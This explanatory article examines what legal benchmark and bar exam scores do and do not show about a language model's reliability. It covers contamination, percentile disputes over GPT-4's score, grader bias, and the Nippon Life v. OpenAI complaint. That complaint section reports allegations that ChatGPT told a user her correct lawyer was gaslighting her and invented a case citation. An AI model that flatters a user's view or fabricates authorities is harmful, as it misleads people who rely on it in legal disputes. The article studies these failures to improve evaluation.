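# Legal benchmark scores as evidence that a language model is reliable

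## Legal benchmarks and what their scores are used to show

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers, vendors and litigants also cite the scores as evidence that a model's legal work deserves trust. For example, a litigant without a lawyer might file a brief drafted by a chatbot in a contract dispute. If the other side challenges one of its statements of law, the litigant might reply that the court can accept the statement because the model passed the bar exam, which most US law graduates must pass to practise. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) also uses a passing bar exam score, that of OpenAI's GPT-4, to introduce the technology's potential. How much weight the judge should give the litigant's argument depends on how a model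 produces answers and what a score measures.

### How a model answers and what a benchmark counts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Given a question, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Further training on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers makes it respond more helpfully to questions.

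That procedure does not look up the law. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer". Some legal products, called retrieval-based tools, search a legal database and have the model answer from the results. With or without a search, a model can hallucinate, meaning it confidently states something false or something its cited source does not support. In a brief, a hallucination may be a nonexistent case or a real case cited for a point it did not decide.

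A system that works by prediction can still be right most of the time, and benchmarks measure how often it is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. On a multiple-choice law test, the task is to choose an option and the usual metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right has an accuracy of 75%.

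That percentage doesn't show which questions the model missed or how serious its errors were. A model that misses 20 questions in 200 scores 90% whether the misses are spread over seven subjects or all fall in real property, and a trivial error lowers the score as much as one that would lose a client their house. The score also depends partly on chance. If the 200 questions were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 75% would be compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 81%. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in a benchmark, and the uncertainty of that estimate. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

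### Four kinds of legal test

Legal tests differ in how much of a lawyer's work they cover. The sample items below were invented to show the formats.

The best-known multiple-choice test is the Multistate Bar Exam (MBE), which has 200 questions on seven subjects, including contracts, evidence and torts. A question might read: "A homeowner offers a painter $3,000 to paint a fence and says that the painter may accept only by letter posted by Friday. The painter accepts by telephone on Thursday. Is there a contract? (A) Yes, because the homeowner learned of the acceptance in time. (B) Yes, because a telephone call is quicker than a letter. (C) No, because the offer allowed only one manner of acceptance. (D) No, because every contract for services must be in writing." The answer is C. Marking takes no legal skill, random guessing scores about 25%, and the model does not have to explain its choice.

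An essay exam gives candidates the facts and asks them to find the issues: "Dana lent her car to Lee, knowing that Lee had been drinking. Lee hit a cyclist who was riding at night without a light. Discuss the cyclist's claims." A good answer covers Lee's negligence, Dana's decision to lend the car and the cyclist's own carelessness. The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) combines essays and practical writing tasks with the multiple-choice MBE, which counts for half of the total score, according to *About the MBE* from NCBE, the body that writes the exam.

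Essays need a grader who knows the law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven experts from a university law faculty each marked one subject for issue identification, legal analysis, application to the facts, structure and clarity. Expert grading is slow, so researchers often use a second model as the grader. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. It gave 28 models and model configurations 861 exam questions and 276 prompts built from real Chinese judgments, then compared machine grades with human ones on a subset. The correlation was 0.91 on exam answers, where the grader had a reference answer, and 0.31 on the case analyses (1 would be perfect agreement).

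In a statute-application test, the model receives a rule and must apply it to given facts: "Section 4: An owner of more than three dogs must hold a licence. Section 5: A dog under six months old does not count for section 4, unless the owner is offering it for sale. Mara has three adult dogs and a four-month-old puppy, which she has advertised for sale. Does she need a licence?" She does, because the exception for young dogs does not cover a puppy offered for sale, so it counts as her fourth dog. Since the question includes the rule, it mostly tests statutory reasoning, which is deciding what a written rule requires on given facts.

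An open research question requires the model to find the law itself, without being given a rule or answer options. An example is "May a commercial tenant in Ohio withhold rent because the landlord has not repaired the roof? Cite the controlling authority and any authority against it." To mark the answer, someone must look up and read each cited authority, then search for any the answer omitted. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' AI rules, Williams (2026) stresses the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a fabricated citation because it appears in the answer, but can find an omitted controlling case only by redoing the research.

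This last format comes closest to practice and is the most expensive to score, which helps explain why the most publicized scores tend to come from the other formats. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks across all fields used complete real-world tasks. In Williams's view, even LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks built by lawyers and computer scientists, has this limit. It can show whether a model identifies a type of contract clause or interprets a statute, but people who want to rely on the model need its failure rates on the briefs, filings and memos that lawyers produce.

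### From a score to reliance

The litigant's argument moves from an exam result to a particular answer in a particular brief. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate the measurement (15 of 20 answers correct, say) from the interpretation someone puts on it and from the claim that person then makes. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. For legal work the gap contains at least these propositions:

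1. The model gave right answers on the test.
2. It knows the law that the test covers.
3. It can reason from a rule to a result on new facts.
4. The product that people actually use performs as well as the model did in the test.
5. That product performs well in this jurisdiction (the country, state or court system whose law governs the matter) and on the law as it stands now.
6. Its remaining errors are rare and mild enough for this use.

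Each claim can be false even if all the claims above it are true. Suppose a lawyer wants to know how long a client has to sue over a defective machine. The usual US rule for sales of goods allows four years from delivery and lets the parties agree on a shorter period of at least one year. The model chose the right option on an exam question about this rule.

A model may answer a benchmark question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it allows a model to score by memorisation, which means reproducing or recognising text without working out the answer. The model may fail when the same question is put in unfamiliar words. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) rewrote questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, including professional law. The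 rewritten questions described key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy on law across six models fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. This figure is rough because there were only about 17 law questions, and accuracy may have fallen simply because the indirect wording was harder to follow.

A model that knows the four-year rule, however the question is phrased, can still fail to reason correctly from it. For example, the client's contract might have a clause that cuts the period to eighteen months. The model recites the rule but overlooks that it lets the parties shorten the period, and so answers "four years".

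A better model applies a rule to a contract clause correctly when a short exam problem gives it both. But a law firm's product may have to find the clause in a 90-page scanned contract, and if it passes the model only the pages its search ranks highest, the model may never receive the clause. Less visible differences in setup also affect results. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites research in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed results by double-digit percentage points. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 in its High configuration and 79.7 in its Medium configuration on the same exam questions, so a reported score is incomplete without the setting.

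If the product does find the clause, it may answer "eighteen months" in a state whose law voids such clauses, or whose legislature changed the rule last month. An MBE score would not show whether a model is likely to make this mistake. Jacksonville University's *MBE Resources* explains that the questions are based on generally accepted principles unless they specify otherwise. A model can therefore do well on them and know little about any one state's law.

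Finally, suppose the product gives the right deadline for the right state in 97 cases out of 100. That may be accurate enough for a first sort of old files that a lawyer will read anyway. But if a firm uses the product as the only source for the dates in its calendar, three clients in every hundred will have a wrong deadline, and a missed deadline can permanently end a claim. Williams makes the same point about fabricated citations, where a rate that is tolerable in an exploratory memo may be intolerable in a filed brief, and adds that the risk also depends on how serious an error is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes that, for regulation, "no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity", and leaves it to those who deploy a system to justify its use in their own setting.

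None of these failures changes the exam result. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A score may be good evidence that a model can answer more questions of the same kind but poor evidence that it can be trusted to handle a client's deadline without supervision.

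### Why a pass means more for a human candidate

States let people practise law partly on the strength of this same exam, but for a human the exam is one of several safeguards. Corbo counts at least seven years of higher education before a candidate normally sits it. NCBE describes the MBE as "only one of a number of measures" of competence to practise. The highest court in each jurisdiction controls admission, and new lawyers often start under a senior lawyer's supervision. Lawyers also have a continuing duty of competence and can be sanctioned or lose their licence. A model that passes the exam has none of these safeguards. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, an insurer suing OpenAI over a user's ChatGPT-assisted litigation argued that ChatGPT may be able to pass a bar exam but "has not been admitted to practice law" anywhere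 in the United States.

An exam result also reveals more about a person than about a model. A human candidate has not seen the questions before and has to apply what they learned elsewhere, whereas a model may have seen the same questions in training and, given the size of its training data, has almost certainly seen similar ones. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* argues that this lets a model succeed with shallower reasoning than a person would need, and that bar exams overweight subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. The paper dates from the GPT-4 period, and only testing a current model can show how shallow its reasoning is. The paper's objection that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day" applies to any model.

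NIST has begun testing models on data they cannot have seen, but its programme is not a legal exam. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will initially cover models that process images as well as text.

Human candidates have also complained to bar examiners that the exam is unrealistic, and it is changing. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions sat the first NextGen UBE, which NCBE designed around the work of newly licensed lawyers. The Bar Examiner, a publication for those who run the exams, says the old UBE will last be given in February 2028. Until then, "the bar exam" can mean either version, so a judge who hears that a model passed it should ask which exam it took.

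### What a high or low score is still worth

A high exam score is some evidence that a model will do well on other legal tasks. Han and colleagues found that models with higher scores on exam questions generally did better on case analyses too, with a correlation of 0.82. That is a strong correlation, especially since most of the exam questions were American and all the cases were Chinese. A buyer with no other information would do better to choose a model with a high exam score than one with a low score.

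The exam is much less useful for ranking models near the top. Removing the two weakest models from the published scores lowers the correlation to about 0.67. GPT-5.4 Mini and three Gemini Flash entries finished within a point of one another on the exam, yet the automatic grader put GPT-5.4 Mini more than nine points ahead on the cases. Two practising lawyers, who marked ten of the case prompts, ranked it behind all three. The automatic grader was a GPT-5.5 model, and Han and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it favours its own family's style. Ten prompts are too few to settle the order. Han and colleagues advise against choosing a model for case work from exam rankings alone.

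Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A high score may reflect things other than legal ability, but there is little reason to expect a model that fails short, self-contained questions on settled law to do better with a long file and a contested point. A low score deserves to be taken seriously as a warning unless the model lost marks over formatting, which is worth checking because Bean and colleagues note that some benchmarks require output formats that are difficult in themselves. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Command R+, the bottom two models in Han and colleagues' exam table, were also the bottom two on the case analyses, according to both the automatic grader and the lawyers.

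## Identifying the claim that a score is cited to support

People cite the same exam result for different purposes. A developer may want to show that a new model performs better than the old one, while a litigant may want a judge to accept a statement in a brief. These purposes require different evidence, so a judge or regulator should first establish what the person citing a score wants it to prove.

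### Bar exam publicity since 2023

The best-known score dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported the company's statement that GPT-4 had placed in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had placed in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also called GPT-4 "more reliable" than GPT-3.5. These statements compare GPT-4 with human candidates and an older model, but they don't give an error rate for legal work.

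Martinez (2024), who questions how OpenAI arrived at the percentile, reports that the company displayed it on several web pages and in its technical report, and that news outlets and legal scholars repeated it. Katz, Bommarito, Gao and Arredondo titled their own paper "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam". According to the abstract, as relayed by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they tested a "preliminary version" of GPT-4 on the whole UBE, including the essays and practical tasks. The title does not mention that the version was preliminary.

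Chief Justice Roberts of the United States Supreme Court chose AI as the subject of his *2023 Year-end Report on the Federal Judiciary* (Roberts, 2024). In a sentence that the lawyer Matthew Butterick quotes in a critique, Roberts wrote that, according to law professors, AI could "apparently" get B grades for law school work and "even pass the bar exam". He hedges the claim, attributes it to other people, and draws no conclusion from it about the accuracy of legal work. He also wrote that hallucination had led lawyers to file briefs "with citations to nonexistent cases" (quoted in GigaLaw's *Chief Justice Report Acknowledges Risks, Rewards of AI in Court*), and he advised that "any use of AI requires caution and humility" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A party who cites the report for the exam result should therefore expect the other side to point to its passage on hallucination.

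In 2025 publicity shifted to law school exams. In a study excerpted by TaxProf Blog (2025), law professors graded OpenAI's o3 model on the same curve as their students. It earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, an older model, GPT-4-turbo, would have received grades between B+ and D. This is good evidence that models quickly got better at writing exam answers. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, asked how far a model with these grades is from doing paralegal work or a summer associate's assignments. We can't tell from the grades, because neither job consists of answering a professor's question on facts the professor has supplied.

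An advertisement can invite the same inference in one line. Suppose a vendor describes its research tool as "built on a model that outscored 90% of bar candidates". The statement is about the model, but many buyers will take it as a promise about the tool. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), two lawyers at the firm Brown Rudnick are more cautious, noting that chatbots lack a lawyer's accountability and advising companies to send legal questions to their in-house lawyers.

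### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has cited the bar exam result against OpenAI in a pending case, which it filed in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois on 4 March 2026. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, counts the case among the first about whether AI-assisted briefs amount to practising law without a licence. He also cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, so the question is likely to come up again.

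In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges the following. Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits under her employer's policy for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life approved the claim in August 2019 but ended the benefits in November 2021, and she sued. The two sides settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, which meant she could not bring it again.

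A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that the release and the dismissal ruled this out. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. The motion, which Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted, argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards.

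Many more filings followed. Nippon Life counts 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case. Dela Torre had also sued two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life to that case. Nippon Life counts 44 motions and similar papers there, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask the court to accept something as fact without proof. One request cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause. Nippon Life alleges that no case has that name and citation, and that the cited pages contain cases about overtime pay and job discrimination. When someone asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it summarised the supposed decision and gave the same citation and year.

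Almost all of this is allegation. The main finding that Nippon Life quotes comes from an order of 13 February 2025, in which the court denied the motion to reopen and upheld the settlement. The court held that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The quoted passages contain no finding about ChatGPT. Commentators have sometimes presented allegations as findings. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) states that courts found that dozens of her motions served no legitimate legal purpose, but in the complaint that description is Nippon Life's own.

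Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the court's process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it says the litigation cost, and $10 million in punitive damages, plus costs and legal fees. It also asks for a declaration that OpenAI broke the Illinois licensing statute and for permanent injunctions barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

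Nippon Life mentions the bar exam once in its 50-page complaint. It accepts that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Exam "with a combined score of 297", but uses the score only to contrast passing an exam with holding a licence.

Commentators have given the score a larger role than the complaint does. The complaint does not allege that OpenAI's bar exam marketing directly contributed to Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer, or that she had heard of the score. It quotes her view of ChatGPT as "a tool specifically designed to help" people who represent themselves. Eran Kahana, the technology lawyer who wrote the Stanford Law School article, argues that the marketing "invited reliance" and incorrectly says that the complaint identifies it as a direct contributor to her belief. The law firm Epstein Becker Green gives the same account in the National Law Review's *The Case Was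 Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026).

Kahana's argument can work without that reading of the complaint. He would treat ChatGPT as a defective product and ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen that people in legal disputes would rely on it. Advertising the bar exam score is relevant to that question even if the score was accurate, because a company that advertises a score as proof of ability can expect some customers to believe it. Proving that the advertising caused this harm would also require evidence that Dela Torre knew of the score and acted on it. Kahana acknowledges that no court has yet applied product liability law to a generative AI system in this context.

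Both articles also misdate a change in OpenAI's terms, placing it in October 2024. Nippon Life's complaint alleges that OpenAI first prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice on 29 October 2025, and the Daily Journal repeats that date. Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025, almost ten months before the date in the complaint. That undercuts Kahana's sequence, in which OpenAI recognised the risk, dealt with it inadequately and harm followed.

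OpenAI first responded publicly that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. On 15 May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT, because it is not a person, "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

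Nippon Life answered that a company is responsible for the tool it makes. It argued that OpenAI's training of the model showed its intent, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting "to have its cake and eat it too" by promoting ChatGPT as helpful for legal work while describing it to the court as a predictor of words. The two positions are not flatly inconsistent, since a program might produce correct legal answers without the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's claims require. But OpenAI's statement about legal skill would be awkward for anyone citing ChatGPT's bar exam score as proof of that skill.

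The licensing claim is also difficult because Nippon Life relies on a statute that forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise law. Illinois also has a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon Life did not plead it. The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. A ruling for Nippon Life at this stage would mean only that its allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that ChatGPT gave bad advice or that the bar exam publicity misled anyone.

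### Four types of claim

People usually cite an exam score to support one of four claims: that the model knows the law, that it reasons like a lawyer, that a particular product is accurate, or that a particular answer is right.

An exam score best supports the claim that a model knows the law. The ideal evidence would be correct answers to many unfamiliar questions on the relevant subjects, and an exam provides some of this for the law it covers, as of its date. But a model can earn a respectable grade despite a serious gap in its knowledge. In the study on TaxProf Blog, o3 got a B or B+ in administrative law without knowing that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision had overruled *Chevron*, the leading precedent on when courts should defer to a government agency's reading of a statute. A client who asked it how a court would review an agency's decision could have received an answer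 based on overruled law.

To support the claim that a model reasons like a lawyer, a test needs problems that the model cannot answer from memory. A tester can invent a rule, or change one fact in a familiar problem and see whether the conclusion changes when it should. Essay scores are better evidence of reasoning than multiple-choice scores because the grader can see the steps. But examiners write neutral questions, so a bar exam score gives little indication of how a model will respond to a user who is pressing for a particular answer, as clients often do. Dela Torre allegedly asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT criticised the lawyer's letter for dismissing her feelings and missed that it was right about the law. A good lawyer would have read the release before answering and told her that the advice was correct, as the court's order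 later confirmed.

The best evidence that a product is accurate is a test of the version on sale, using tasks like the customer's, in which someone checks the answers against the sources. The underlying model's exam score doesn't provide an error rate for any product built on it. An accuracy figure also needs a unit, such as the citation or the whole memo. If 95% of a product's citations are correct and the errors are independent, a memo with 20 citations has only about a 36% chance of having no citation errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95% figure to a customer who needs every citation in a memo to be correct.

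Whether a particular answer is right depends on the law and the facts, so the evidence for it is the case or statute itself. Someone has to find it, read it, and check that it is still good law and applies to the facts. After those checks, an exam score adds no evidence that the answer is right. According to Nippon Life, looking up the citation was enough to expose the problem with *Carr v. Gateway*, whereas ChatGPT repeated the error when asked.

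When no one has checked a disputed answer, a model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it is right, because disputed answers are not typical. Suppose a model makes 100 statements of law in a set of briefs, and 95 are correct. The opposing lawyer challenges four of the five wrong statements and five of the correct ones. Four of the nine challenged statements (44%) are then wrong, although the model's overall error rate is 5%. A judge who applied the overall rate to a challenged statement would trust that statement far too much.

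### Questions for anyone who cites a score

A judge, lawyer or regulator can pin the claim down with five questions.

1. What do you want the score to prove? The answer should fit in one sentence. "The model passed the bar exam, so this contract is enforceable" is a claim about one answer, and the court can decide it by reading the contract and the law.

2. Which model and version took the test, and did the same one produce this work? Nippon Life attributes the bar result to ChatGPT, but its complaint also explains that ChatGPT may give different subscribers different models. It does not state which one Dela Torre used. Without that information, nobody can connect the score to her filings.

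3. Which test was it? "The bar exam" may mean the whole UBE or only its multiple-choice part, and a simulated exam is not an official sitting. The date matters too, because the law may have changed since.

4. What were the conditions? The answer should cover what instructions and materials the model had, whether it could search, how many attempts it made and who marked the answers. Mistakes in the setup can lower a score as well as raise it. The professors who tested o3 failed to give it a key part of the instructions for their secured transactions exam, and it received one of its lowest grades.

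5. What task is the model doing now, and how does it differ from the test? A model that did well when the examiner supplied all the facts may now be working from a client's one-sided account. It may also have to find the law itself, for a user who cannot tell whether the result is right.

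## Checking how the score was produced

GPT-4's 2023 bar exam result is the best example for learning to check how a score was produced. Newer models have far overtaken GPT-4, but people still cite the result. It is also unusually well documented, because the researchers who ran the exam published their method and an outsider then repeated part of it.

### How GPT-4 scored 297

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of the UBE. Their affiliations include Casetext, a legal technology company that OpenAI thanked for helping to run the exam.

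The multiple-choice questions came from past exams, and NCBE sells them as a full-length practice test. The researchers ran the test three times for each combination of prompt and settings, marked it by computer and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, against about 68% for human candidates.

The written questions were the six essays and two practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. GPT-4 received one sub-question at a time, whereas human candidates receive each question whole. The researchers split the questions because they had found that GPT-4 then gave more detailed answers. They also lightly reworded the essay sub-questions into complete sentences. Two of the four authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the answers together, comparing them with sample good answers released by the states. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical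 tasks, where 4 is generally a pass. Its weakest essay, on civil procedure, got 3.5.

GPT-4 earned 157 of 200 points for multiple choice, 84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the practical tasks. The total of 297, which OpenAI reported as 298, is well above the pass mark, which varies by state from 260 to 273. The written points match a direct conversion of the marks, since 4.2 out of 6 is equivalent to 84 out of 120. Real examiners instead scale written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores, so 297 approximates what a state would have awarded.

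### Top 10% of which candidates?

OpenAI's technical report placed GPT-4's bar exam score in the "top 10%" without naming the comparison group. The National Conference of Bar Examiners publishes no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

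Comparing a model's score with February examinees' scores makes the model look better, because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. February scores are still lower. The average MBE score was 131.2 in February 2026, according to NCBE (2026), and 140.7 in July, according to The Bar Examiner. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) gives the same cause in its headline.

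Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

So the same answers put GPT-4 in the top 10% of one group overall and near the bottom of another on the written parts. The last row comes closest to a comparison with lawyers. Its first figure is the share of passing first-time candidates who score below GPT-4. About 62% of all first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So about 31% pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the value in his conversion table for a score of 300.

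The lower rows are also estimates, because Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from published averages and pass rates. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile on this exam means less than it would on a test used to rank law school applicants.

Martínez ran the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure, but he could not confirm the written marks. State examiners use a detailed marking guide and train their graders, who practise on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues did not report using a marking guide or trained bar graders, and they knew they were marking a model's work. However, outside lawyers who marked some samples blind gave equal or higher marks. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points too high, correcting it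 would lower the model's percentile on the written parts from 42nd to 24th among first-time candidates. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam, because its uncorrected score was 28 points above the pass mark.

### Choices that raise or lower a score

Martínez also tested how the wording of the instructions affected GPT-4's score on the same multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was also given worked examples and a full description of the task. That difference moves it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among candidates who passed, on this part of the exam. Typing a question into a chatbot is closer to the simple request.

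The score also depends on how many attempts are made. In an earlier paper, Katz and Bommarito reported a headline MBE score of 50.3% for an older OpenAI model. That was the score with the best combination of prompt and settings, and Katz and colleagues later pointed out that the averages were 42% to 46%. A more generous rule counts a question as correct if any of several attempts is right. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 99.2% with three independent attempts at each question, because it would have to fail all three to lose the mark. A client who receives one answer would still have only an 80% chance of getting a correct one.

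Search tools can change a score in either direction. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models for the 2025 qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. They did not know the questions in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted one set of answers per model. On past papers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had scored 77.9% without search and 88.4% with an elaborate search of statutes and judgments, so they used that search in the exam, where GPT-4.1 scored 74%.

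The developers later tried a simpler search on the same 50 questions, and the score rose to 78%, or to 84% when the search query included the answer options, which a lawyer with a real question would not have. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with the simpler search than from memory. In the exam, a usage limit stopped it after 30 questions, of which it got 20 right, so its score was either 40% or 67% depending on whether the unanswered questions count. With only 50 questions, chance explains some of these differences, but the drop from 88.4% to 74% is a good reason to distrust a score from questions that the developers used to choose their setup.

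A comparison is also hard to interpret when the models had different tools. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a model of that name, describes a blind study in which experts preferred the model's answers to legal questions over those of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Thomson model could search licensed legal databases, while the others could search the open web. The report presents the study as a test of whole systems, which is fair and useful to a buyer, but the result does not show that the model itself is better at law.

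Multiple-choice questions usually make a model look more capable than free-text questions do. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on four Indian multiple-choice exams but scored below the humans it was compared with on written papers. Free-text questions also show larger differences between models. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a study of Taiwanese exams, models differed far more on open questions than on multiple choice.

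Current models can still do well on written answers. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Thai bar essays were harder for the models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models scored between 8 and 20 out of 30, with a pass mark of 15. The paper reports that two models passed, but it also lists a score of 16 for a third, GPT-5.4 Pro. Of the 42 students, 15 passed.

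### Who marks the answers

The Polish exam also had a written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. The official jury marked the models' drafts, and Karp and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o, mark them against criteria from the exam's official documentation. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

The jury gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. It would have passed all three and ranked Claude first, and it scored Bielik's draft only slightly below the others, although the jury found it much worse. The widest gap was in the use of legal provisions. The jury gave every draft 0 out of 30 because the models had misapplied the law or merely repeated provisions from the case file, while GPT-4o gave every draft 28. On language and style, GPT-4o gave every draft 8 out of 10, while the jury gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7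 and Bielik 3. The jury also found GPT-4.1's draft convincing at first glance, before they checked the law.

GPT-4o marked poorly even when given the correct legal analysis, so a reference answer does not guarantee good marking. However, this was one older grader marking three drafts of one case, and Han and colleagues' automatic grader agreed well with human marks on exam answers. A model grader's marks therefore need to be checked against expert marks on a sample of the same kind of work. The check should cover how high the marks are as well as how they rank the answers, because a grader can rank answers correctly and still pass work that should fail.

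Choosing a grader that did well on the exam may not help. In the Thai study, the model that did worst on the exam, Grok 4.1 Fast, was the best grader on one measure, though eight models are too few to establish a pattern. According to its *Legal Agent Benchmark initial results*, the legal AI company Harvey has models from several families grade each piece of work repeatedly and averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of one grader's preference for its own family's style, but it cannot correct an error that all the graders miss.

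Human marks vary as well. On the same three Indian written papers, five graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro totals ranging from 194 to 215.5. All five placed it below the human comparison, which is more informative than any one total. Even computer marking of multiple choice can go wrong. Karp and colleagues' program took the first separate "a", "b" or "c" in a reply as the answer. In Polish, "a" is also a common word for "and", so a correct reply that began with an explanation could be marked wrong.

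### Right answers and right reasoning

A candidate can pick the right option for a bad reason, so some testers mark the explanation too. In March 2026 the legal research company Descrybe published a test of its new product, DescrybeLM, against three general-purpose models on 200 MBE practice questions, with web search switched off. Descrybe (2026) reports these results:

| System | Correct answers | Reasoning score |
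|---|---|---|
| DescrybeLM | 200 (100%) | 99.70% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 187 (93.5%) | 93.41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 184 (92.0%) | 91.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 (88.5%) | 89.03% |

The reasoning scores add less information than they seem to, because each is within 0.6 points of the share of correct answers. The averages don't show whether nearly every correct answer had sound reasoning or the grader gave high marks to any explanation that ended at the right option. It would be more useful to count the correct answers that relied on a wrong rule or a misread fact. LawNext's *AI legal research startup Descrybe launches legal reasoning tool* (2026) reports that DescrybeLM had none. DescrybeLM's 27 imperfect scores were mostly for saying too little about the wrong options or for relying on a different but defensible rule.

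Descrybe's own team ran the test and graded the answers with a version of GPT-5.2, which is from the same family as one of the competitors. The company took sensible precautions. A human expert wrote the marking guide before scoring began, and Descrybe hid each answer's source from the grader and published the scoring log. It also disclosed that each system answered each question only once and that any of the systems, including its own, might have been trained on the questions. It did not test DescrybeLM against other legal research products, which many law firms would consider as alternatives.

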